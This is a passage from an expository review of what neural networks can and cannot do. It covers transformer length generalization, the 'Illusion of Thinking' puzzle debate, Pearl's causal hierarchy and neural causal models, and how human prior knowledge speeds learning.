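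People arguably also come to such a test with years of practice, since they already speak a language. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that people need this particular kind of practice. The result is still strong evidence against the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still argue that the trained network implements a symbol system, and testing this would require examining how it computes its answers.

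### Why longer inputs are a separate problem

Transformers have a version of Marcus's problem when they process texts longer than those in training. Many learn a separate code for each position in the text. If no training example is longer than 30 tokens, training never adjusts the code for position 31, just as it never adjusted the weights from the fifth digit. Other ways of encoding position avoid this fault, but they don't ensure that the network learns a method that works at every length.

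*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes a way to predict when a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can compute, and RASP-L is a version restricted to operations that transformers learn easily. According to the RASP-L conjecture, the transformer will tend to handle longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

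Suppose a network is copying the input *c a f b* and has written *c a*. It can find *a* in the input and copy the next letter, *f*. This works for any length as long as no letter repeats. In *a b a c*, two different letters follow *a*, so the network has to keep track of its position instead. According to the summary of experiments in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), copying without repeated tokens, counting and sorting carry over to inputs longer than those in training, while addition, parity and copying with repeats usually don't.

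The conjecture also suggests remedies. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last column. If the network writes the ones digit first and each digit has a label for its column, every step needs only two digits and a carry. With such changes, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* reports the first strong results for transformers trained from scratch on sums and parity strings longer than those in training. Another approach, the looped transformer, applies the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for longer inputs, so a method that handles one bit per round can continue for as long as necessary.

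Abbe and colleagues doubt that training will easily find a solution just because it has a short program, since they expect a large transformer with random starting weights to mix many computations together. In 2024, Xinting Huang and colleagues gave the conjecture firmer support by proving that an idealised learner, which always picks the simplest transformer that fits the short inputs, will succeed on longer ones for a precisely defined class of tasks. The proof does not cover gradient descent, although their experiments mostly agreed with the theory.

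### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple asked whether reasoning models had overcome such limits. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
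- Checker Jumping: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping forwards.
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor near someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested language models on puzzles of increasing size, running each model 25 times at each size and checking every move with a simulator. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at around eight (255 moves). It could not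 solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They took this as evidence that the models had trouble following logical steps, not just finding them. This is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, where the method specifies every move. It is less convincing for Checker Jumping, where the method was a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to search for the solution.

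### Output limits and an impossible puzzle

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the experiment's design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the original test counted these cases as failures. In Tower of Hanoi, an answer for 13 disks takes roughly 82,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, but the models could write only 64,000. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

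The revised version of Apple's paper drops the impossible cases and the towers of more than 12 disks, but those cases don't explain the main result. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 moves, far below any token limit, and River Crossing with three pairs does have a solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also reports mixed results. Models solved River Crossing with over 100 pairs when the boat was large enough, but still had trouble at around eight disks. Those large crossings are easier than they sound because, in a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across a pair at a time without separating any actor from their agent.

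The programs are harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues object that solutions to such puzzles are common in training data, and that using a tool is different from reasoning. But a correct program encodes the general rule, and people who know the rule would also make mistakes if they worked out a thousand moves in their heads. Fodor and Pylyshyn drew this distinction between what people know and what they manage to do. A critic who uses it to excuse people's trouble with nested sentences needs a reason not to extend it to language models.

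### Small errors over many steps

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of the collapse that involves no failure of reasoning. They suppose that attention is always slightly off, that these errors build up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. From this they derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, *q*, the number of directions in which errors can go, and *r*, the level of noise. When *q* = 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

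$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a smooth formula like this produces what looks like a sudden collapse in accuracy. With an illustrative *r* of 0.0001 and *c* equal to the number of moves, accuracy is nearly 100% for five disks, 92% for six, 46% for seven, 14% for eight and 4% for nine.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the idea on the Tower of Hanoi. They labelled the disks randomly, so that a memorised solution would not work, and supplied a simple rule for which disk to move. For move 12, for example, the binary form is 1100, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted this decline well. It also fitted most of the other results from about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks and three models.

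A good fit doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right, and some results point to a different problem. The formula didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did fit when the prompt prescribed one method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had used different methods for numbers of different lengths. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but only after move 100 with 10 disks. Small errors probably explain much of the collapse, but the models also seem to apply rules inconsistently.

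If errors build up over a long text, keeping the text short should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system asked a language model for one move at a time, gave it only the strategy and the current position, and compared several answers to correct errors. Because the surrounding program did the bookkeeping, the result shows what the whole system can do, not the network alone. But the system still needed a network that could apply the rule to unfamiliar positions.

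### Newer models and the failures that remain

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues repeated this kind of test with nine puzzles and six models in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all cases and Google's Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth difficulty level, while most models failed from the third onward. But no model got past the easiest level of Sudoku, and all of them failed on the hardest Checker Jumping puzzles.

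Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching instead of real reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli's formula shows why that inference is weak for puzzles whose solutions grow exponentially. The test also counted answers in the wrong format as failures. The Sudoku result cannot reflect a limit of transformers in general, because the small transformers that Brösamle and Eckstein trained to search and summarise solved very hard Sudokus. It also provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026, which came out after the test. The best of those rarely failed even on Mohsenvand's thousand-digit sums, another long and exact task.

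In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) review scattered studies of such errors. They distinguish three kinds of failure: those they consider intrinsic to the architecture, those limited to particular applications, and those in which a small change to a question changes the model's answer. They leave open whether language models reason as people do.

The review covers one failure very close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's original example. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Training had made the parent's name more likely to follow the celebrity's, but had done little to make the celebrity's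 name more likely to follow the parent's. The same models can usually reverse a sentence when it is in the prompt.

Training on text in both directions reduces the problem, so "intrinsic to the architecture" is too strong for this case. Language models can usually recombine information in their input, much as Lake and Baroni's transformer did with its miniature languages. They are still less reliable at recombining facts stored in their weights, and at repeating an exact step hundreds of times in one long text.

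## Can neural networks reason about cause and effect?

The argument about causal models that Bergal passed on goes back largely to Judea Pearl. It is about data, whereas the limits on parity and long sums come from architectures and training. Some questions about causes can't be answered from records of what happened, no matter who studies them.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions into three levels.

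| Level | Activity | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | $P(y \mid x)$ |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ |

The *do* in the second row means that someone sets *X* to *x* from outside. The third expression is the probability that *Y* would have been *y* if *X* had been *x*, given that *X* was actually *x'* and *Y* was *y'*.

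A shop's records show how much people bought when prices were high, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its prices tomorrow, since it may have raised prices only when demand was strong. Pearl held that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A system that only optimises properties of observed data, whatever they are, therefore can't answer questions above the first level. He added that no learning machine of the time could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes.

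### Two models with the same data

A structural causal model describes a system with one rule for each variable. The rule sets the variable's value from its direct causes and some random input. An intervention replaces one rule with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

Take two models of two variables. In the first, *X* is a fair coin and *Y* copies it. In the second, *Y* is the coin and *X* copies it. Both models produce (0, 0) half of the time and (1, 1) the other half. Now someone sets *X* to 1. In the first model *Y* still copies *X*, but in the second *Y* is still a coin toss:

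$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{first model:} &\quad P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 1 \\
\text{second model:} &\quad P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}
\end{aligned}
$$

A learner that has seen only pairs of values has no basis for answering differently in the two models. If it answers 1, it is off by 1/2 in the second model, and if it answers 3/4, it is off by 1/4 in both. More pairs or a bigger network won't help, and a person who had seen only those pairs would do no better.

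Observational data can also suggest the wrong causal conclusion. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an invented example of a drug. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take it than among those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. This is because the doctors in the example are good at picking the patients the drug helps, and it would harm many of the others.

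### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are the norm. For almost every structural causal model, some other model gives the same observational probabilities but different probabilities for some intervention. Another gives the same probabilities for all interventions but different ones for some counterfactual. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being an exception. The first result, about observations and interventions, holds for every model.

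A medical trial can illustrate the difference between interventions and counterfactuals. Suppose half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment might have no effect on anyone. Alternatively, half of the patients might survive only if treated, and the other half only if untreated. A randomised trial would give the same result in both cases. But a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, and would have survived without treatment in the second.

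The theorem applies to any method of drawing conclusions from data, not just neural networks, and Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no amount of data or computing time gets around it. They also warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since modest assumptions can be enough. Suppose *A* and *B* are unrelated to each other but both are correlated with *C*. If we assume that this pattern isn't the result of effects that happen to cancel out, *C* cannot be a cause of *A* or *B*, because *A* and *B* would then be correlated. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes the general strategy as assuming that the true model belongs to some smaller class, often based on expert knowledge.

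People reason about causes constantly, so they must get information from more than passive observation. They try things out, as Pearl says children do when they play. They also know that effects don't come before their causes, and they learn a lot about causes from what other people tell them. A network could in principle use all of these sources.

### Networks that represent causal models

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which each rule is a feedforward network. Each network computes one variable from the values of its direct causes and some random numbers between 0 and 1. Replacing that network with a constant simulates an intervention on the variable. The paper proves that for every structural causal model whose variables have finitely many values and whose arrows form no loops, some neural causal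 model gives the same answers on all three levels. Suitable weights therefore exist for causal reasoning about any such system, but whether a network can learn them is a separate question.

They also proved that the causal hierarchy theorem applies to neural causal models. Such a model can match the observational data perfectly and still be wrong about interventions. In the two-coin example, one network can toss a coin for *X* and another can copy the result to *Y*, or the reverse. Both versions have the lowest possible loss, so the loss doesn't steer gradient descent toward the true one.

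Xia and colleagues supply the missing information as a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A made-up example shows how much the diagram matters. Half of a population is young, and 80% of the young exercise, compared with 20% of the old.

| | Healthy if they exercise | Healthy if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 90% | 80% |
| Old | 60% | 50% |

Overall, 84% of those who exercise are healthy, against 56% of those who don't, a difference of 28 points. But age affects both exercise and health. If it is the only thing that does, the right calculation is

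$$P(\text{healthy} \mid do(\text{exercise})) = \sum_{\text{age}} P(\text{healthy} \mid \text{exercise}, \text{age})\, P(\text{age})$$

which gives 75% with exercise and 65% without, so the effect is 10 points. Now relabel the rows "light" and "heavy", and suppose that exercise makes people lighter and nothing else affects both exercise and health. The numbers are the same, but the effect of exercise is now the full 28 points, because part of it works through weight. Pearl notes that for a diagram like the one with age, no observational data could support or refute the assumptions.

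Even with a correct diagram, the data may not determine an effect, usually because of a hidden common cause. Xia and colleagues test for this by training two copies of a neural causal model on the same data and diagram, one to make the effect as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If both give the same value, the data and the diagram together determine the effect. With the two coins and a diagram that allows both an arrow from *X* to *Y* and a hidden common cause, the copies could give values as far apart as 1 and 1/2. With perfect training and unlimited data, the test is correct for every diagram. Simulations with eight diagrams, four of which determined the effect, supported the method.

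In *The Book of Why*, as quoted by Xia and colleagues, Pearl similarly limited his claim about deep learning to systems that "use only rung-one data and do not have a causal model".

### Learning by acting

A learner that can act can tell the two coin models apart without a diagram. It can set *X* to 1 twenty times. If *Y* is 1 every time, either the first model is true or something with a probability of about one in a million has happened. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore place reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding its successful actions, on the second level.

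Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a network could learn the general skill of working out causes. They used an LSTM with 192 hidden units and gave it a new system of five variables in each episode. One variable was hidden, and each possible causal link had a strength of −1, 0 or 1. This allows $3^{10}$ = 59,049 systems, and they kept 408 for testing. The network had four steps to gather information. The program then set one variable to −5, and the network had to pick the variable that would have the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. Its weights were frozen during the tests, so it had to work out each new system from what it had observed in that episode.

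One version of the network could only observe, although it could ask to see cases in which a chosen variable happened to be 5. Dasgupta and colleagues compared it with a calculation that used the exact correlations but treated an intervention like an observation. Suppose *X* affects *Y* with strength −1, and *Y* is −5. Someone who only observed this would infer that *X* was about 2.5 on average. But if the program set *Y* to −5, *X* would still average around 0. The network earned more than the calculation (*p* = 0.00006), and it did so only when the variable in the quiz had causes of its own, which is when observing a value and setting it support different conclusions.

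Dasgupta and colleagues describe this as causal reasoning from observational data alone. That is accurate for the tests, but the rewards in training came from interventions. The variables also had a fixed order, and in every system the causal arrows ran only from earlier variables to later ones. The network could learn this rule, which would rule out one of the two coin models in advance. The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because training supplied the missing assumptions.

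Another version could set variables itself. It did only slightly better overall (*p* = 0.06), but much better when a hidden variable affected the one in the quiz (*p* = 0.00001), where observation generally isn't enough. A third version answered counterfactual questions about what would have happened in the previous step under a different intervention. It beat the second version, and its advantage came from cases where two variables tied for the highest expected value and only the random influences in that step determined which was higher. The networks also chose their experiments well, earning more than networks that intervened at random.

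These systems were tiny, and a network could experiment in them freely, whereas a network learning medicine this way would have to experiment on patients. The results still refute the claim that a network needs a built-in notion of causes to learn to reason about them.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Language models learn mostly by predicting text, without acting on anything. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that Pearl's argument still doesn't fully apply to them, because passive data can include the results of interventions.

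Researchers trained a transformer to imitate records of an expert working with systems of five variables, *A* to *E*. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then took the action that would raise a target variable the most. In the training records, *D* never affected *E*, even indirectly. In the tests, the strongest influence on *E* ran through *D*. The network experimented, discovered the connection and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. To succeed, the network had to intervene during the tests rather than only observe.

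The network also learned which experiments to run. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that were relevant each time. The network learned to experiment on just those five, and it did so even with combinations it had never seen in training.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, one property (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. The model wasn't told which property mattered, but could alter objects to find out. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three properties mattered. The model could apply the same strategy to the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar properties, so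 the result is better evidence of what the model could do with a good prompt than of how it usually behaved.

One reply to Pearl is that reading about an experiment instead of doing it doesn't turn its results into observational data. The internet is full of scientific papers, accounts of people fixing their computers, and explanations of why something worked. Explanations can also resolve ambiguities in the examples. In one experiment, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the reward alone didn't show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about one property, either shape or texture, later chose objects by that property.

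Pearl made a similar point about language models in a 2023 interview. He explained that they get around the barrier between the levels because their training text already contains causal information, put there by people with causal models of the world. He thought they could cite this information without having had access to the data behind it. This doesn't contradict his theorem-like claim, since the text is more than a record of observations, but it means the claim covers far fewer systems.

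Lampinen and colleagues expect networks that also train by acting to develop more reliable strategies than those that only learn passively. The systems they tested were small and had no loops.

### Training on simulated worlds

A network can also acquire causal assumptions from simulations. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a transformer with 7.3 million weights on millions of randomly generated causal models. They drew a table of observational data from each model, then intervened on one variable, the "treatment", and recorded the outcome. The network had to predict this outcome from the observational table. Training took 48 hours on one ordinary graphics card. Once trained, the network can take a new table and predict the effect of an intervention without a causal diagram or further training.

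This method does not escape the causal hierarchy theorem. Robertson and colleagues proved that training pushes the network towards the best possible average prediction for the mix of simulated models. Suppose half of the simulations that produce matching coins have *X* causing *Y*, and half have *Y* causing *X*. The ideal network then answers

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$$

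If *X* causes *Y* in 90% of the simulations, it outputs 0.95. Either output is the best estimate if the real world resembles the simulations, and more coin data will not change it.

Robertson and colleagues tested the network on six kinds of causal structure, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It predicted the effects of interventions much better than a network of the same type trained on the same simulations without interventions, and about as well as methods that were given the true causal diagram. One of the six structures had a hidden common cause that made the exact effect impossible to determine. For that structure, the network gave a wide range of possible outcomes, about as wide as it should have been. The network also did well on real data about phone sales and law students, but the "correct" answers in those tests came from a model built on a widely accepted diagram, not from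 real interventions.

*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh Meresht, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger assumption. All its simulations satisfy ignorability, which means that the measured variables are enough to separate the treatment's effect from the reasons people received it. In the exercise example, this holds if age is the only common cause. *CausalPFN* reports better average performance than other methods on three standard sets of test problems.

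The two assumptions lead to different errors. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares methods in several settings. In the back-door setting, researchers can adjust for the measured common causes, as with age. In the front-door setting, a hidden common cause affects both treatment and outcome, but the treatment works only through a measured intermediate step. For example, if smoking caused cancer only through tar in the lungs, measuring tar could reveal smoking's effect even if an unknown gene promoted both smoking and cancer. The table gives the methods' errors under default conditions.

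| Method | Back-door | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| Neural predictor inside a standard back-door method | 0.143 | – |
| Neural network with the front-door formula | – | 0.227 |

CausalPFN is more accurate than Do-PFN when CausalPFN's assumption holds, but its error more than doubles when the assumption fails. Do-PFN, which was trained on a broad mix of causal structures, does about equally well in both settings. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) likewise finds that such networks differ mainly in the causal structures assumed in their simulations.

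### Does the credit belong to the network?

Some critics object that causal inference is not a matter of predicting one quantity from others (regression). In their view, a network can estimate how often young people who exercise are healthy, but the causal part of the work is deciding to average over age and not weight, and that decision comes from a diagram and a formula. They see the network as a useful subroutine and credit the method around it. They also attribute reinforcement learning's ability to handle causes to the practically unlimited experiments it runs in toy worlds, not to deep networks.

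The comparison of methods gives this objection some support. In both settings, the most accurate approach in the table combined a neural predictor with an explicit causal method that someone had chosen for that setting. Someone who knows which setting applies should use that knowledge to choose the method.

But a network can also learn to carry out the causal part of the calculation. Do-PFN learned from examples to predict the effect of an intervention from a table of data, without being given a formula for each problem. This treats causal inference as a prediction problem, with each simulated world as one example. People still supplied the causal knowledge by writing the simulator and deciding what to include in it, and the objection is right that ordinary regression on observational data cannot do the job. As with the program that fed Mohsenvand's network three cells at a time, it matters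 whether the objection is about the network or the whole system.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that if an agent makes the best possible decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal model of that environment. If its decisions are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate.

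A betting game shows how the reconstruction works. An agent bets on whether *Y* will be 0 or 1 and wins if it is right. Before each bet, someone tells it how the environment has changed: with probability *q* they will set *X* to 1 and leave *Y* alone, and otherwise they will set *Y* to 0. If *p* stands for $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$, the chance that *Y* is 1 equals *qp*. A good agent therefore switches its bet from 0 to 1 when

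$$q\,p = \tfrac12$$

If the agent switches its bet at *q* = 0.625, *p* must be 0.8. In the first coin model it would switch at *q* = 0.5, while in the second it would never have a reason to bet on 1. An outsider can therefore learn the effect of an intervention by varying *q* and watching the bets, without asking the agent about it. Richens and Everitt extended this idea to whole causal diagrams.

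The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must know what has changed and handle every mixture of a wide class of interventions on the environment's variables. Its decision must not alter the variables that determine its reward, so the bet in the example cannot influence *Y*. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, since an agent needs no model if the same decision is always best. The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions.

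Both sides of the debate can use the theorem. Critics can infer that a network without a causal model will fail under some change of conditions, and defenders can reply that a network that keeps adapting successfully must have the relevant causal knowledge, even if nobody built it in. But nobody can test an agent under every change the theorem covers, and an agent that handles only a few familiar changes may need much less causal knowledge. The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent stores its knowledge or how training could produce it.

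### Causal parrots

In 2023 Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". They accept that text contains causal facts, but argue that a model can repeat one it has often read, such as that smoking causes cancer, just by learning a correlation between words that happen to describe a cause. In an earlier paper, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, Willig and coauthors wrote that such models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and should not be expected to generalise.

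The first half of this argument is a good reason to distrust some high scores. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 correctly identified the cause in 97% of a standard set of pairs, such as altitude and temperature. Anyone who has read enough about the weather can answer that example without analysing any data. The second half of the argument doesn't follow. Chinchilla generalised in a small way when it succeeded with a property that had never mattered in its examples, and whether a larger model can reason about new causal systems needs to be tested.

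Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, goes further than Pearl and argues that better causal reasoning would not fix AI's errors. He holds that machines fail because computation cannot produce understanding. Even a perfect score on a causal test would not settle this claim, because it is about an inner property.

To keep models from reciting memorized answers, researchers write questions about made-up systems. Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two such tests in 2023. CLadder has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a diagram and gives the necessary probabilities, much like the exercise example, and some variables have nonsense names. GPT-4 got about 62% right, compared with 50% for guessing. With a prompt that led it through the calculation step by step, it got about 70%.

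The other test, Corr2Cause, gives a model a list of which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model must judge whether a causal statement follows. A typical task would be to conclude from the pattern of *A*, *B* and *C* described earlier that *C* does not cause *A*. The 17 language models that Jin and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. Further training on such questions raised their scores a lot, but the scores fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the sentences. The models had therefore probably learned features of the wording.

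Both tests supply all the information that the answer requires, and an ordinary program can work it out, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not explain these failures. The models failed to carry out a procedure, as they did on long sums, and written reasoning helps with that. In 2025 Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar found that reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did much better on Corr2Cause than earlier models. The scores from 2023 are therefore poor evidence about what current models can do.

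Even if networks scored higher on these tests, they would still face a harder problem in real research, where nobody supplies the diagram. Someone has to judge whether a hidden common cause might explain the data, or find an experiment that would rule it out. Lampinen and colleagues point out that human experts struggle with this too, as the long disputes over hidden causes in medical research show.

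## Can neural networks use the prior knowledge that humans bring to a task?

People usually know a great deal about how the world works before they start on a problem. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued that this knowledge is why people learn so much from so little data, and that the neural networks of the time lacked most of it. This knowledge includes intuitive physics, such as an infant's expectation that objects are solid and don't vanish, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. People also build new concepts from familiar parts, so they can see an unfamiliar letter as an arrangement of pen strokes.

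Someone who sees one example of a new written character can recognise it in another person's handwriting, split it into strokes and make up more characters in the same style. The standard dataset for teaching networks to read digits has 6,000 images of each digit.

### Two hours against 924

Lake and colleagues' best-known comparison uses the Atari game Frostbite. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo, avoiding bears, birds and the water. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind trained a network called DQN on this and 48 other games, starting from scratch each time with only the pixels and the score. A professional gamer practised for about two hours per game. DQN played Frostbite for about 924 hours and replayed each moment about eight more times in training, but it scored less than a tenth as many points as the gamer.

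An improved version of DQN from 2016 scored below 3.5% of the gamer's score after two hours, when random play gets about 1.5%. It reached 46% after 231 hours and eventually 83%. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and each beat the gamer's average within 20 minutes of practice. Someone who knows Frostbite can also switch to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible or beating a friend by just a little, whereas DQN would need retraining for each one.

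A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since people come to the game with years of relevant experience and DQN with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people never start from scratch and that machines meant to learn like people shouldn't either. They expected future networks to have such knowledge, whether engineers built it in or the networks learned it from related tasks. They were criticising the networks of 2016 and how people trained them, not claiming that no network could do better.

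Neural networks have closed some of the gap in learning speed without any prior knowledge of the world. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, whose median score across 26 Atari games was above human level after two hours of play. It starts from random weights, but it learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan, which is close to the model-building that Lake and colleagues had recommended. On Frostbite, it still scored far below the gamer.

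### Taking the knowledge away from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) made a game harder for people by removing clues, to find out which prior knowledge matters. Players have to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature, but they get no instructions. All versions had the same layout and shortest route, and 120 new players tried each one.

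| What Dubey and colleagues changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders looked like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns hid where one could walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects looked like something else, such as a deadly coin | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the background patterns, but no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
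| Objects looked like plain blocks, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Players clearly benefited from knowing what a key is for. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. Two broader assumptions mattered more: that things that stand out are worth visiting, and that things that look alike behave alike. Infants also seem to acquire these assumptions before they learn to recognise particular objects.

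With all visual clues hidden, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues more than doubled the pay to keep people playing. The average time of 20 minutes therefore probably understates the difficulty. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

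Dubey and colleagues then trained a network by reinforcement learning on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. The network needed about four million actions on the normal version, compared with about 3,000 for people. Hiding what objects were, where they were, or where the player could walk made no significant difference to the network. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, which they attribute to its convolutional design, so even this network had one human-like prior from its architecture. The figures are averages over five successful runs, so they don't show how often training failed.

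Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game with a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Writing the knowledge in by hand

A direct way to give a machine such knowledge is to program it in. Two of Lake's co-authors, Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum, did this with Pedro Tsividis and others in 2021. Their agent, EMPA, receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. It assumes that a game's rules describe what happens when objects touch, gives each possible rule a probability, and updates these probabilities as it plays. It makes objects collide to learn more about the rules, and it tries to win by searching for a good sequence of moves under the rules it currently rates as likely.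 On 90 games in the style of Atari, it learned within minutes, roughly as fast as people did and far faster than networks like DQN.

EMPA shows how much the right prior helps, but not how a machine could acquire one. Its designers decided in advance that the world consists of objects, what form the rules could take, and what could count as a goal. They also wrote the test games in a description language that suited these assumptions. Tsividis and colleagues did not test EMPA on the original Atari games, which supply only pixels, not a list of objects. A language that could describe a wider range of games would allow many more possible rules, and there would soon be too many to search.

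This objection is weaker if EMPA is meant as a theory of human learning, since infants may well be born with some notion of objects. But if EMPA is meant as an engineering method, the programmer still has to do most of the work.

### Where a network can hold a prior

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner needs some prior to do better than guessing on new cases. A network can get one from its architecture, its starting weights, training on many tasks, or text in its prompt.

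Convolution is the standard example of a prior built into the architecture. A layer that turns a 100 by 100 pixel image into another of the same size has 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million weights if every output has its own weight for every input, but only nine if all the outputs share one filter of three by three pixels. What the filter learns about a ladder in one corner of the screen then applies in every other corner. The same kind of sharing let a network copy Marcus's odd numbers.

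The starting weights matter because training usually leaves many solutions open. Take a network with two weights that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a single training example in which both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. Gradient descent always changes the two weights by the same amount here, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{start at } (0,0) &\;\rightarrow\; \text{end at } (1,1)\\
\text{start at } (3,1) &\;\rightarrow\; \text{end at } (2,0)
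\end{aligned}
$$

Both networks fit the example perfectly, but on the new input (1, 0), one gives 1 and the other gives 2. Pretraining, or training first on a large general dataset, is a way of choosing a good starting point.

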